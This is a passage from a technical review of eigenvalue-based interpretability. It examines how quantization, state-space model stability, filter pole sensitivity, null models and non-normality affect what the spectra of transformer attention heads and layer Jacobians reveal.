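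In all six models, the large singular values stayed relatively steady while the small ones rose. Weyl's bound explains why the large ones stayed steady, since it limits the change in any singular value to the norm of the error. The small ones rise because rounding errors spread over all directions, including those the original matrix hardly stretched. In GPT-2, the relative error of a singular value was roughly inversely proportional to the value. The fit was nearly perfect in some layers (R² of 0.99) but weak in the first layer (0.42).

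This flattening raises the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Huang and colleagues present the increase as a theorem, but in their experiments it occurred in most layers, not all. They also write in the main text that the largest singular values shrank the most, which contradicts the theorem. The numbers make more sense as relative errors of 2–5% for the largest values and up to 18% for the smallest.

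Training at 4 bits can have a different effect from rounding finished weights. In one experiment, the stable rank under 4-bit training was higher than in ordinary training for the first ten steps, but by step 100 it had fallen to 1.00, compared with 1.08 in the ordinary run. Anyone making a claim about quantization should therefore specify which of the two they mean.

As with fine-tuning, the eigenvalues can still change a lot. If we rotate the fragile matrix with rows (1, 100) and (0, 2) by 45 degrees, we get the matrix with rows (51.5, 50.5) and (−49.5, −48.5). Its eigenvalues are still 2 and 1. Rounding its entries to a symmetric grid that contains zero and 51.5 has these effects:

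| Precision | Eigenvalues | Largest singular value | Copying score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | 2 and 1 | 100.0 | 1 |
| 8 bits | 2.03 and 0.81 | 100.2 | 1 |
| 7 bits | 1.63 ± 6.38i | 100.2 | 0.25 |
| 6 bits | 1.66 and 1.66 | 99.7 | 1 |
| 5 bits | 3.43 and 0 | 99.6 | 1 |
| 4 bits | 0 and 0 | 103.0 | undefined |

The largest singular value never changes by more than 3%, but the eigenvalues change erratically. The copying score is worse at 7 bits than at 6 or 5. Testing a strongly non-normal matrix at only one precision could therefore be misleading.

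### What to expect in attention heads

Trained heads may be much less fragile than this example. In a model with a 4096-dimensional residual stream and 128-dimensional heads, the rounding errors estimated above for W_V and W_O would combine to a relative error of about 1.3% in the 128-by-128 core matrix W_VW_O at 8 bits and 22% at 4 bits.

If the two factors are random and unrelated, the core behaves much like a Ginibre matrix, whose eigenvalues fill a disc, with neighbours about 10% of the disc's radius apart. Rounding to 8 bits would shift a typical eigenvalue by at most 1.3% of the radius, so most would remain recognizable. Rounding to 4 bits could shift one by 22%, past several neighbours.

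Rounding would affect a strong copying head much less. Suppose W_O is the transpose of W_V and the two have separate rounding errors. Before rounding, the core is symmetric, and if the weights are otherwise random, its eigenvalues lie between about 0.7 and 1.4 times their average. Rounding to 4 bits adds an error to the core with a norm of about 8% of that average. Because the original core is symmetric, no eigenvalue can move further than this, and the copying score stays above 0.99.

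These calculations are for idealized heads, and real heads probably fall between them. The calculations suggest that a high copying score in a nearly symmetric head should survive even 4-bit rounding, but the individual eigenvalues of a head with a moderate score may not.

The evidence about real heads is indirect. The *SELF* signature still identified models after quantization, but it does not isolate eigenvalues or individual heads. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) calls the use of mechanistic tools on quantized models preliminary. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) kept the heads that matter most for a retrieval task at 8 bits while rounding other activations more coarsely. This generally helped more than protecting random heads, but the gains were small. Rounding activations does not change the weights, so it can damage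 a head's behaviour without changing its OV or QK eigenvalues.

The direct test suggested for fine-tuning would work here too, and a researcher would only need to round the weights of a public model.

### State-space models store their eigenvalues

State-space models with a diagonal Λ store their eigenvalues directly, so rounding one entry changes only that eigenvalue, by exactly the rounding error. Λ is still often the part of the model most sensitive to rounding, because the model multiplies the state by it at every step.

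Zhao, Torchet and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Quantizing Small-Scale State-Space Models for Edge AI*, using S4D, a model with a complex diagonal Λ. Their smallest network had 3,850 parameters and recognized handwritten digits from a sequence of pixels with 97.2% accuracy. When they rounded one matrix at a time, the input and output matrices tolerated 4 bits with little loss, but rounding Λ to 8 bits lowered accuracy sharply. When they rounded all the weights and activations, the networks failed below 8 bits, even with up to 512 heads instead of 16.

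They propose instability as the cause. The state stays bounded only if every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1, putting it inside the unit circle of the complex plane. Zhao and colleagues rounded the real and imaginary parts separately, which gives a square grid, and this rounding can move an eigenvalue from just inside the circle to outside it. For example, on a grid with steps of 1/8, the eigenvalue 0.95 + 0.28i becomes 1 + 0.25i, and its magnitude rises from 0.990 to 1.031. Over 100 steps, the original eigenvalue shrinks a signal to 38% of its size, while the rounded one makes it about 21 times as large.

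To prevent overflow, the researchers clipped the real and imaginary parts of the state to between −50 and 50 after each step. Clipping does not move the eigenvalues back inside the unit circle or restore the original memory. The networks still lost accuracy at 8 bits, so instability may not fully explain the loss. The study uses a 3-bit grid to show how quantization can move eigenvalues outside the circle, but it does not report how many eigenvalues of the trained networks did so.

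Rounding can also change memory when a real eigenvalue is close to 1. An eigenvalue of 0.999 gives a memory of about 1,000 steps. On a grid with steps of 1/128, the nearest value is 1, which makes the memory infinite. But signed 8-bit integers only run from −128 to 127, so the largest value they can represent with this step is 127/128, or about 0.992, which reduces the memory to about 127 steps. In both cases, the eigenvalue changes by less than 0.007.

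Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by retraining with the rounding included. In a network with 64 heads, with Λ and the state at 8 bits and everything else at 4 to 6 bits, accuracy was 39% after rounding and 96% after retraining. When Λ had few bits, retraining worked best if they kept the rounded Λ fixed and trained only the other weights. The network could therefore do the task with altered eigenvalues once its other parts had adapted, so a change in eigenvalues does not by itself mean that the network has lost a function.

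Other studies also found that Λ needs more precision than the rest of the model. *Q-S5* (Abreu, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) trained a similar model on the same kind of digit task, with rounding included from the start. The model reached 99.3% accuracy with an 8-bit Λ and 4-bit weights everywhere else, but only 12.7%, barely above guessing, when Λ was also 4-bit. In *QMamba* (2025), rounding only the transition values of a small vision model to 4 bits lowered accuracy by 66.8 percentage points.

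Mamba removes the risk of instability by storing the logarithm of a decay rate and computing each eigenvalue as e^(−rate × step size), which always lies between 0 and 1. With a step size of 1, an eigenvalue of 0.999 has a rate of about 0.001, whose natural logarithm is −6.9. Rounding that logarithm to the nearest 0.1 changes the rate, and so how long the memory lasts, by at most about 5%. When Nux Li rounded the logarithms in Mamba-2.8B more coarsely, to 4 bits, the relative error in the state grew by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 as the model read the text, although every eigenvalue remained below 1.

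Rounding the running state can also cause errors in these models, even though it leaves the transition matrix, and therefore its eigenvalues, unchanged. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the report on a language model that combines Mamba and attention layers, found that storing the state in 16 bits instead of 32 could make answers up to 40% longer when the weights and activations were in 8 bits.

### The precedent of digital filters

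Engineers met the same problem in digital filters, which process a signal with a linear recurrence. They call the eigenvalues of the recurrence poles, and a filter is stable only if all its poles lie inside the unit circle. Nux Li rounded the transition matrices of four standard filters and recorded the largest pole magnitude:

| Filter | Unrounded | 16 bits | 12 bits | 10 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
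| Butterworth, 4 poles | 0.915 | 0.916 | 0.934 | 1.011 | 1.134 |
| Chebyshev, 4 poles | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.950 | 1.062 | 1.141 |
| Elliptic, 4 poles | 0.970 | 0.967 | 0.995 | 1.002 | 1.140 |
| Chebyshev, 6 poles | 0.984 | 1.012 | 1.134 | 1.202 | 1.602 |

All four filters became unstable at 10 bits, and the one with six poles was unstable even at 16 bits. Rounding the input and output matrices did not move any of the poles.

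These poles move much further than the eigenvalues of a diagonal Λ because the filters store the coefficients of a polynomial whose roots are the poles. If the constant coefficient changes by a small ε, a root p shifts by about

−ε / [(p − p₂)(p − p₃)⋯]

where p₂, p₃ and so on are the other roots. *Error-Bounded Fixed-Point Design of Super-Sample-Rate IIR Filters* (2026) derives a related formula, following earlier work by Kaiser, with a similar product of differences in the denominator. When the poles lie close together, the product is tiny and the shift is large.

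Suppose a filter has poles at 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96. Changing the constant coefficient by 10⁻⁷ shifts the pole at 0.96 by about 0.002. Now suppose an engineer builds the same filter from two sections, one with poles at 0.90 and 0.94 and the other with poles at 0.92 and 0.96. The same change to the second section's constant coefficient shifts the pole at 0.96 by only 0.0000025 and doesn't affect the first section's poles. This is why engineers usually split large filters into sections with one or two poles.

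Poles computed from the single polynomial can be inaccurate even with 64-bit numbers. *Descriptor System Tools (DSTOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) gives an example with poles at −1, −2, ..., −20. With about 16 digits for each coefficient, the software computed inaccurate poles from the polynomial, while a version built from the separate factors kept the poles at full accuracy.

A diagonal state-space model applies this idea fully, with one eigenvalue per section. Recurrent networks with a full weight matrix lack this protection. Some designs keep the recurrent matrix orthogonal, which places all its eigenvalues on the unit circle. However, *On Orthogonal Recurrent Neural Networks Quantization* (2024) notes that rounding generally destroys the orthogonality and that the error compounds as the network reapplies the matrix.

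### A Jacobian measured before and after rounding

Nux Li also made the most direct measurement in a language model, using Huginn. Huginn feeds its state back through an adapter and then through a core of ordinary transformer layers. The adapter is a linear layer that combines the state with the embedded prompt. Rounding only the adapter to 4 bits, with one scale per row, reduced agreement with the original model's predictions to 10.5%, while rounding only the core left it at 87.9%. The core's layers add their output to the state, so part of the state passes through unchanged, whereas the adapter replaces the state.

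Nux Li computed the largest eigenvalue magnitude of the Jacobian for one pass through the loop, using the state after 32 passes, for each of 30 prompts. Rounding the adapter raised the average magnitude from 1.064 to 1.145. The magnitude exceeded 1 for nine prompts before rounding and for all 30 afterwards. A magnitude above 1 means that small disturbances in some direction eventually grow, so the increase seems to explain the failure.

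But the result depends on where one evaluates the Jacobian. At states from a modified loop with an extra path around the adapter, the same rounding lowered the average magnitude by 0.34. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that the size of the largest eigenvalue is a poor guide to robustness when the Jacobian is non-normal. In a second looped model, 4-bit rounding reduced accuracy on mathematics problems to zero, although the error in the state levelled off within about four passes. The model apparently settled into a different state, so it could fail without runaway growth in the error.

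*Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar threshold in behaviour. On Sudoku puzzles, the error from 8-bit rounding shrank with each pass and accuracy stayed at 84%. With 4-bit rounding and a single scale per matrix, the error in the answers grew and accuracy fell to zero. An eigenvalue crossing 1 could produce this pattern, but the error sizes alone are not enough to confirm it.

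### Precision when computing eigenvalues

Many published language models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only about eight significant binary digits, so even an "unquantized" model may contain rounding errors. Rounding to bfloat16 changes a weight by up to 0.4%, and typically by about 0.15%, roughly a sixth of the 8-bit error estimated above. Between 0.5 and 1, bfloat16 values are 1/256 apart, so 0.999 rounds to 1.

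Converting the stored weights to 64-bit numbers is exact, but it does not recover the digits that rounding removed. The resulting eigenvalues are those of the stored model, which are the right ones for studying how that model works. For a model in 4 or 8 bits, the stored integers first need to be multiplied by their scales, because the integers alone form a different matrix.

The calculation should also run in 64-bit arithmetic, including the multiplication of W_V and W_O and the folding of normalization gains. In 32-bit arithmetic, a good eigenvalue routine makes errors equivalent to changing the matrix by roughly 10⁻⁷ of its norm, and the condition number then magnifies them. For the fragile matrix, whose norm and condition numbers are all about 100, the error could be around 0.001, compared with around 10⁻¹² in 64-bit arithmetic.

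*An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) shows how 32-bit arithmetic can create false findings in a related calculation. It tests whether a gap computed from attention matrices is exactly zero. Gaps that should have been zero came out as large as 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic, the same size as the smallest truly nonzero gaps, but stayed below 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ in 64-bit arithmetic.

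Computing the eigenvalues in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic is also a quick test of how sensitive they are to rounding. If an eigenvalue differs visibly between the two results, storing the weights in bfloat16 has probably already moved it a long way, because bfloat16 rounding errors are tens of thousands of times larger than those of 32-bit arithmetic.

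## Do eigenvalues explain what a layer does, beyond chance and architecture?

An eigenvalue pattern may stay the same after retraining, fine-tuning and quantization because the network's architecture forces it to. Such a pattern would pass every stability test but carry no information about what the network has learned.

In *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, O'Desky (2026) computed the eigenvalues of the symmetric part of the QK matrix (the average of the matrix and its transpose) for all 9,512 heads in 14 language models. In every head, exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues were negative. A head with 64 dimensions has 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues, regardless of what the head does.

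The reason is the head's low rank. In a 768-dimensional residual stream, a QK matrix M of rank 64 sends a 704-dimensional space of vectors to zero. Every x in that space has xᵀMx = 0, and so xᵀSx = 0 for the symmetric part S, because xᵀSx = xᵀMx. But xᵀSx is positive for any nonzero combination of eigenvectors of S with positive eigenvalues, so no such combination lies in that space. S therefore has at most 768 − 704 = 64 positive eigenvalues and, by the same argument, at most 64 negative ones. Almost any query and key weights together read from 128 independent directions, which gives S 128 nonzero eigenvalues, so there must be 64 of each sign.

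O'Desky's theorem implies that half the eigenvalues of S are negative in every head, so about 32 of the 64 largest should be negative if the two signs have similar magnitudes. Migliarini had earlier found 33 negative eigenvalues among the 64 largest in one GPT-2 head and suggested that they caused the head's "self-suppressing" behaviour, but a count this close to 32 doesn't support that interpretation. Training does affect the magnitudes, so a claim about them could still be informative.

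### Null models

A null model is a matrix or network that shows what the eigenvalues would look like without learning. Null models differ in which properties of the trained network they preserve, so each rules out a different explanation.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian random matrix | The matrix's dimensions | All other structure |
| Trained singular values with random singular vectors | How strongly the matrix stretches vectors | The relation between its input and output directions |
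| Attention weights shuffled within each row | The causal mask and how concentrated each row is | Which tokens receive the attention |
| The same network before training | The architecture and the initial weights | Everything learned, including any growth of the weights |

A random matrix has about as many complex eigenvalues as the Jacobian of a trained transformer layer, so a high share of them isn't enough to show that the layer learned rotations. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) found that about 98% of the Jacobian's eigenvalues were complex in every layer of three language models, and concluded that trained transformers send information through rotations at every depth. *Complex Random Matrices have no Real Eigenvalues* (2016) quotes a theorem that an n-by-n Gaussian matrix has about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues. For n = 4096, the size of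 two of the three models' Jacobians, that is about 51, so 98.8% are complex. The skip connection adds the identity matrix to the Jacobian, which moves every eigenvalue by 1 but doesn't make any of them real.

Jamil and Kapadia (2026), in *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, report that all 1,776 attention heads they examined in five models are "dynamically unstable". They mean that each head's matrix of attention scores between the tokens of a short text has at least one eigenvalue with a positive real part. They did not compare this with random matrices, which almost always have such an eigenvalue at the sizes they used (10 to 49 tokens). "Unstable" is also misleading, because a transformer passes the scores through softmax and never multiplies a state by them repeatedly.

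The copying score is easier to distinguish from chance, provided the head is large enough. The trace of an n-by-n Gaussian matrix whose entries have mean zero and standard deviation s has a standard deviation of s√n. The eigenvalues evenly fill a disc of radius s√n, so their average magnitude is (2/3)s√n and their magnitudes sum to about (2/3)ns√n. Dividing the trace by this sum gives a random matrix's copying score a standard deviation of about 1.5/n. For n = 64 that is 0.02, so a score of 0.9 in a 64-dimensional head is far beyond chance.

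For the four-dimensional heads that Adhikari labelled, the same formula gives a standard deviation of roughly 0.4. A single small random matrix often has lopsided eigenvalues by chance, although Adhikari contrasted the heads' lopsided eigenvalues with the symmetric distribution typical of random matrices. The most striking QK score, −0.65, which Adhikari interpreted as strong suppression, is less than two standard deviations from zero. The label may still be right, but the score adds little to the behavioural evidence for it.

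OV and QK matrices are products of two weight matrices, so a product of Gaussian matrices is a better baseline than a single one. *On the real spectrum of a product of Gaussian random matrices* (2017) shows that a product of any fixed number of N-by-N Gaussian matrices still has on the order of √N real eigenvalues. A large head with mostly real eigenvalues is therefore unusual compared with either baseline.

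### QK eigenvalues in seven models

Li used a stricter null model in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, keeping each QK matrix's singular values and randomising its singular vectors. The study relies on two measures of how far a head distinguishes direction, so that token i may score token j highly without the reverse being true:

- the antisymmetric share, ‖M_A‖/‖M‖, where M_A is half the difference between M and its transpose, and ‖·‖ here is the square root of the sum of squared entries;
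- the imaginary share, Σ|Im λ|/Σ|λ|, which is 0 when all the eigenvalues are real.

In GPT-2, the null model averages 0.707 on the first measure and 0.608 on the second. A random matrix has an imaginary share of about 0.6, so that value isn't evidence that a head specialises in rotation. Of GPT-2's 144 heads, 141 differed from the null model by more than two standard deviations on at least one measure. Such a difference shows that training has shaped a head, but nearly every head has one, so it doesn't show what a particular head does.

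Li then compared the measures with how attention heads in GPT-2 behave. Previous-token heads tended to have a larger antisymmetric share (rank correlation 0.47), while heads that attend to earlier copies of the same token (−0.59) and induction heads (−0.50) tended to have a smaller one.

The result for induction heads contradicted Li's preregistered prediction that they would be directional. Li's explanation is that an induction head matches the current token against information that a previous-token head has already moved, so its own QK matrix only has to compare information of the same kind. Li had recorded this possibility before computing the correlations, and a further test supports it. For each of six induction heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, Li ranked the earlier heads by how strongly their output overlaps with what the induction head reads. The model's main previous-token head ranked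 first for all six.

### Rotation appears only with rotary positions

The main result is that previous-token heads differ between models. Li took the five strongest in each model and ranked them by imaginary share among all the heads in that model. The 100th percentile is the most rotational.

| Model | Position encoding | Median percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | learned absolute | 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | learned absolute | 23 |
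| GPT-Neo-1.3B | learned absolute | 14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 26 |
| Pythia-410m | rotary, a quarter of dimensions | 89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | rotary, a quarter of dimensions | 85 |
| Llama-3-8B | rotary, all dimensions | 79 |

Models with learned absolute positions add a trained vector for each position to the residual stream, so a head can find the previous token by matching neighbouring position vectors. ALiBi subtracts a penalty that grows with distance from the attention scores, so the QK matrix needs no positional structure. Rotary models encode distance as an angle. Heads that behave the same way can therefore have opposite eigenvalue patterns in different architectures.

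If position encoding made no difference, the three rotary models would take the top three places in 1 of 35 equally likely arrangements, which gives p = 0.029, the lowest value possible with three rotary models out of seven. Treating each head as independent gives p = 0.000025, but heads in the same model share their training, so Li rightly uses the model as the unit. Even 0.029 may be too low, because the two Pythia models have the same design and training data, and counting them as one would leave 15 arrangements and p = 0.067. Still, the separation holds whether Li takes the top one, three, five or ten heads.

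The rotary previous-token heads have an imaginary share close to the null model's value of 0.61, while the median head in each rotary model has fallen to between 0.40 and 0.45. The previous-token heads stand out because they kept a property of random matrices that most other heads lost, so a researcher who looked only for heads that differ from chance could overlook them.

Li also tested whether rotation matters causally. In a rotary head, the attention score at distance Δ is a sum of cosine terms, which are the same for Δ and −Δ, and sine terms, which change sign. Li removed the sine terms from one head at a time in all three rotary models. In each model, induction suffered most when the terms were removed from one of the two strongest previous-token heads. In Pythia-410m, for example, the loss on the induction task rose from 0.52 to 2.24. For at least 92% of heads, removing the terms had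 almost no effect.

This is good evidence that the previous-token heads use the rotary angle, but not that their eigenvalues explain the behaviour. The sine terms are zero at distance 0, so they are not part of the static matrix W_QᵀW_K. Removing them doesn't change that matrix or any eigenvalue Li measured, so a head can lose its function while its eigenvalues stay the same.

The link between the static eigenvalues and the rotary angle is only statistical. Controlling for measures of the angle reduced the imaginary share's added association with previous-token behaviour by 10% to 98%, depending on the model and method. In the two Pythia models, a control with the rotary coordinates deliberately mispaired still reduced it by about a third.

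### The pattern follows the behaviour

Li followed the attention heads of Pythia-410m and Pythia-160m through 22 training checkpoints. Previous-token attention rose from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000 in both models. The weights did not show beforehand which head would become the previous-token head. At step 512, when the behaviour was already forming, that head's share of sine terms ranked in the bottom 4% of heads, but it ranked in the top 10% by step 1,000.

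The difference in eigenvalues took much longer to develop. The median imaginary share of all the heads fell from 0.61 to 0.40 in the larger model and to 0.45 in the smaller one, but most of the drop came after the previous-token and induction heads had formed, as the models trained on roughly a hundred times more text. So for part of training, working previous-token heads had an imaginary share much like that of other heads.

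Li also tested whether networks need the pattern. Two-layer attention-only models were trained from five seeds per condition on sequences that follow a new random rule each time, so the models had to learn induction. Some models could use any QK matrix, while in others a penalty made the QK matrices symmetric or removed the sine terms. All of them learned induction equally well, but the penalized models took longer.

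With learned absolute positions, free models took 600 steps to acquire the ability and symmetric models took 1,740. This was the largest delay in the experiment and the opposite of what Li had predicted. With rotary positions, free models took about 940 steps, symmetric models took about 1.7 times as long, and models with the sine terms removed took about 1.4 times as long.

The symmetric rotary models are the clearest counterexample to the idea that the eigenvalues are the mechanism. A symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues, so the rotational pattern was absent. Yet the previous-token heads attended to the same relative positions as in the free models, because the sine terms still encoded direction. Models without sine terms learned a different solution, in which attention also peaked at the previous token.

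These models are tiny, so the delays may be different in a full-sized language model. But the experiment shows how an eigenvalue pattern could reproduce across seeds without being necessary. If unconstrained training usually finds the quickest solution, most seeds will share that solution's eigenvalue pattern. Similarly, ordinary training of recurrent networks tends to produce a single slow memory even where a chain of neurons would also work.

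### When the causal mask sets the eigenvalues

The eigenvalues of the attention matrix, which contains a head's attention weights for a particular text, are even less informative. In a causal language model, no token can attend to a later one, so every entry above the diagonal is zero. The eigenvalues are therefore the diagonal entries, which are the weights that tokens give to themselves. The first token can only attend to itself, so one eigenvalue is always 1.

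Two attention heads can do different things and still have the same eigenvalues. Suppose a text has four tokens. In one head, every token after the first attends only to the token before it, which passes information along the text. In the other, every token attends only to the first token. Both attention matrices have eigenvalues 1, 0, 0 and 0.

A companion study, *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026), measured the Kreiss constant of these matrices in GPT-2, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B. This constant measures how much repeated multiplication by a matrix can amplify a vector before the long-run behaviour takes over, and it is computed from how far the pseudospectra extend outside the unit circle. The mask forces it to be at least √n for a text of n tokens. With 128 tokens, it was 11.314, the square root of 128, for every trained and every shuffled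 matrix, so a study of seeds would have found perfect agreement.

To see what training adds, Li subtracted the part that the mask forces, the matrix that sends all attention to the first token. Li then compared the remainder with the shuffled null model. Most heads had a lower Kreiss constant than their shuffled versions: 125 of 144 in GPT-2, 330 of 384 in Pythia and 1,021 of 1,024 in Llama. Many of these heads are attention sinks, which give most of their attention to the first token. A small group had a higher constant, and the excess correlated with previous-token behaviour, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.60 in the three models.

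Even this correlation is partly due to how concentrated the attention is. GPT-2's main previous-token head has a constant of 9.6, and shuffling its weights lowers the constant only to 9.1. For two other GPT-2 heads, Li repeatedly multiplied each head's matrix by itself, and the result grew for 19 steps in one and 64 in the other before it shrank. No shuffled matrix reproduced this effect.

The damping by attention sinks also developed mostly after the previous-token and induction heads had formed. Across 13 checkpoints of Pythia-410m, the damping was absent until about 1.1 billion tokens and reached half its final strength at 8.4 billion. The decline in the imaginary share was half complete at the same checkpoint.

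An intervention on Llama-3-8B suggests one cause of the damping. Li fixed the values of three residual-stream coordinates that are normally thousands of times larger than the rest. The share of attention on the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049, and the average Kreiss constant rose from 1.4 to 7.4. The same intervention left these attention sinks in place in GPT-2 and Pythia, so how non-normal a trained head is also depends on the architecture. Fixing random coordinates had little effect, but the intervention severely damaged all three models, so the Llama result comes from a model that no longer worked properly.

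### Predicting what survives many layers

Li next asked how long differences between tokens last as attention mixes them layer after layer. The eigenvalue method takes the largest eigenvalue of each layer's average attention matrix, excluding the one that the mask forces to be 1, and multiplies these values across layers. The table compares its predictions with the measured size of the remaining differences.

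| Model | Measured | Predicted from eigenvalues | Measured ÷ predicted | Same ratio, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 12 layers | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.9 × 10⁷ | 4.8 |
| Pythia-410m, 24 layers | 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7.4 × 10⁶ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Llama-3-8B, 32 layers | 9.7 × 10⁻²² | 7.5 × 10⁻³³ | 1.3 × 10¹¹ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ |

The predictions are too small by seven to eleven orders of magnitude. The four-token example shows how this can happen. The previous-token matrix has one eigenvalue of 1 and three of 0, so the eigenvalue prediction is that one layer removes every difference between tokens. Removing them actually takes three layers, and would take 127 with 128 tokens.

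The paper's abstract describes this error as absent in the shuffled matrices, but that is only roughly true for GPT-2. In Llama, the prediction for shuffled matrices is wrong by a factor of about 17 million in the other direction. The comparison shows that training makes differences last longer than predicted from the eigenvalues, but it doesn't show that the method works well for untrained patterns.

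The very large ratios also come from a simplified model with no skip connections, value weights or MLP blocks. For Llama, both the measured and predicted values are effectively zero. A more useful comparison comes from a more realistic version for GPT-2, in which half of each token's state skips the attention. In that version, 41% of the original difference remains after 12 layers, about 300 times the eigenvalue prediction.

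Li then ran a preregistered comparison of two sets of predictors for the behaviour of individual attention heads. The first set contained eigenvalues, norms and simple descriptions of attention, and the second contained quantities related to pseudospectra. In all three models, the second set better predicted how long differences last, and in two it also improved the identification of previous-token heads. It did not improve the identification of induction heads, for which the first set was enough.

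In all three models, neither set, alone or combined with the other, could predict a head's causal importance, meaning how much removing it damages the model. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* found the same for QK matrices in GPT-2. Removing the antisymmetric part of one induction head raised the loss on an induction task from 0.21 to 1.77, but none of the spectral measures predicted which heads would react this way. Li suggests that a head's importance depends on how it connects to other heads, which no measure of a single matrix can capture.

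### Changing a Jacobian without changing its eigenvalues

Fernando and Guitchounts tested the role of eigenvalues in whole layers more directly. They computed the Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B at 1,000 text samples and analysed each layer's average. They passed only the final token of each sample through a layer, so the Jacobians describe how the layer transforms one token's vector but not how attention moves information between tokens.

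To measure non-normality, they used the Henrici departure:

√(‖J‖² − Σ|λᵢ|²) / ‖J‖

The departure from normality is 0 for a normal matrix and about 0.71 for a large Gaussian one. In Llama it fell from 0.91 in the early layers to 0.47 in the late ones. Most of this decline comes from the skip connection, because the layer's own contribution, J − I, made up 96% of the Jacobian's size in the early layers but only 52% in the late ones. Dividing the departure by these shares gives the non-normality of the layer's own contribution, which stays at about 0.9 throughout. It would therefore be unsafe to treat the layers as nearly normal. However, predicting how far rounding or fine-tuning would move a particular eigenvalue would require that eigenvalue's condition number, which these figures don't provide.

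Fernando and Guitchounts also analyzed the untrained version of OLMo, which helps separate the effects of training from those of architecture. They compared the main input and output directions of each Jacobian using a measure that is 1 for symmetric matrices and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. From before to after training, the average fell from 0.95 to 0.65 in the middle layers and from 0.98 to 0.86 in the late layers. The late layers are therefore nearly symmetric largely because of the architecture, but the drop in the middle layers came with training. Part of that drop could reflect larger weights, because an untrained layer adds little to the residual stream. Random layers with weights as large as the trained ones would be a useful second baseline.

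Training also reduces the number of independent directions in which a small change at the network's input still affects its output. The effective rank of the product of all the layers' Jacobians roughly measures this number. In OLMo, it was about 326 before training and 42 after. The calculation kept at most 512 directions, so the true value before training may have been higher.

They then tested whether the eigenvalues cause this narrowing. Any square matrix can be written in an orthonormal basis so that its eigenvalues lie on the diagonal and all the entries below the diagonal are zero. This is called the Schur form:

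J = Q(Λ + N)Q\*

where Λ contains the eigenvalues and N contains the entries above the diagonal. The fragile matrix with rows (1, 100) and (0, 2) is already in this form, with N consisting of the 100. Setting N to zero leaves the eigenvalues at 1 and 2 but reduces the largest singular value from 100 to 2. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied N by a factor c in every layer and recomputed the effective rank:

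| Model | Non-normal part removed (c = 0) | Unchanged (c = 1) | Doubled (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

Every layer has the same eigenvalues in all three columns, but the effective rank changes by a factor of 18 to 25. The layers' eigenvalues alone therefore don't determine how much information gets through the network.

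According to the paper, removing the non-normal part largely eliminates the bottleneck. That fits OLMo, where the effective rank returns almost to its untrained value. It fits Llama and Gemma less well, because their effective rank is still only around 40, a severe bottleneck in a residual stream with thousands of dimensions. The eigenvalues, together with the bases in Q, may account for much of the remaining bottleneck.

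In one control experiment, the researchers replaced N with a random matrix of the same size, which raised Llama's effective rank to 216. They describe this control as preserving the eigenvalues, but adding a full random matrix generally shifts them, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of changing N. A second control kept Λ and N but gave each layer a random basis, which does preserve the eigenvalues. This raised the effective rank from 7.1 to 16.5 in Llama and from 55.5 to 305 in OLMo, so how the layers' directions line up with each other also matters, especially in OLMo.

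In all of these experiments, the researchers multiplied fixed matrices together. They did not run the altered layers as a language model, so they did not measure how the changes would affect its predictions.

### Eigenvalues as descriptions of head type

Eigenvalues can still help classify heads, even if they don't explain how the heads work. The best evidence comes from GPT-2, where Li calculated what share of the total eigenvalue magnitude in each QK matrix belongs to positive eigenvalues. This share correlated at 0.96 with a measure of how strongly the head matches a token with itself. It also correlated with induction (0.57) and duplicate-token behaviour (0.59), and negatively with previous-token behaviour (−0.63). The results were similar in Pythia. In Llama, the correlation with previous-token behaviour was weaker, at −0.30.

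O'Desky proposes another way to classify heads, by whether the positive or negative eigenvalues of S dominate. S always has equal numbers of each, but their magnitudes can differ. The positive ones dominated in 57% of heads and the negative ones in 14%, and the two sides were nearly balanced in the rest. In GPT-2, this division corresponded well to the main ways the eigenvalue distributions differ between heads, but that comparison used only eigenvalues, so it isn't evidence about behaviour. O'Desky considers the measures useful for classification but says they don't identify what a head computes.

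Jamil and Kapadia showed that the symmetric and antisymmetric parts affect behaviour differently. They removed each part separately from the attention scores of every head in GPT-2 Large and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity rose from 14 to 985 without the antisymmetric part and to 12,034 without the symmetric part. Li tested single heads in the smaller GPT-2 and also found the symmetric part more important overall.

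However, the distinction doesn't require eigenvalues. In GPT-2, the imaginary share did not reliably improve predictions of previous-token behaviour once Li accounted for the antisymmetric share, which is a simple ratio of norms. It did improve them in all three rotary models. Eigenvalues are therefore most useful for finding candidate previous-token heads in rotary models, where a researcher can rank all the heads without running the model on text. In a model with learned absolute positions or ALiBi, the same ranking would put the strongest previous-token heads near the bottom.

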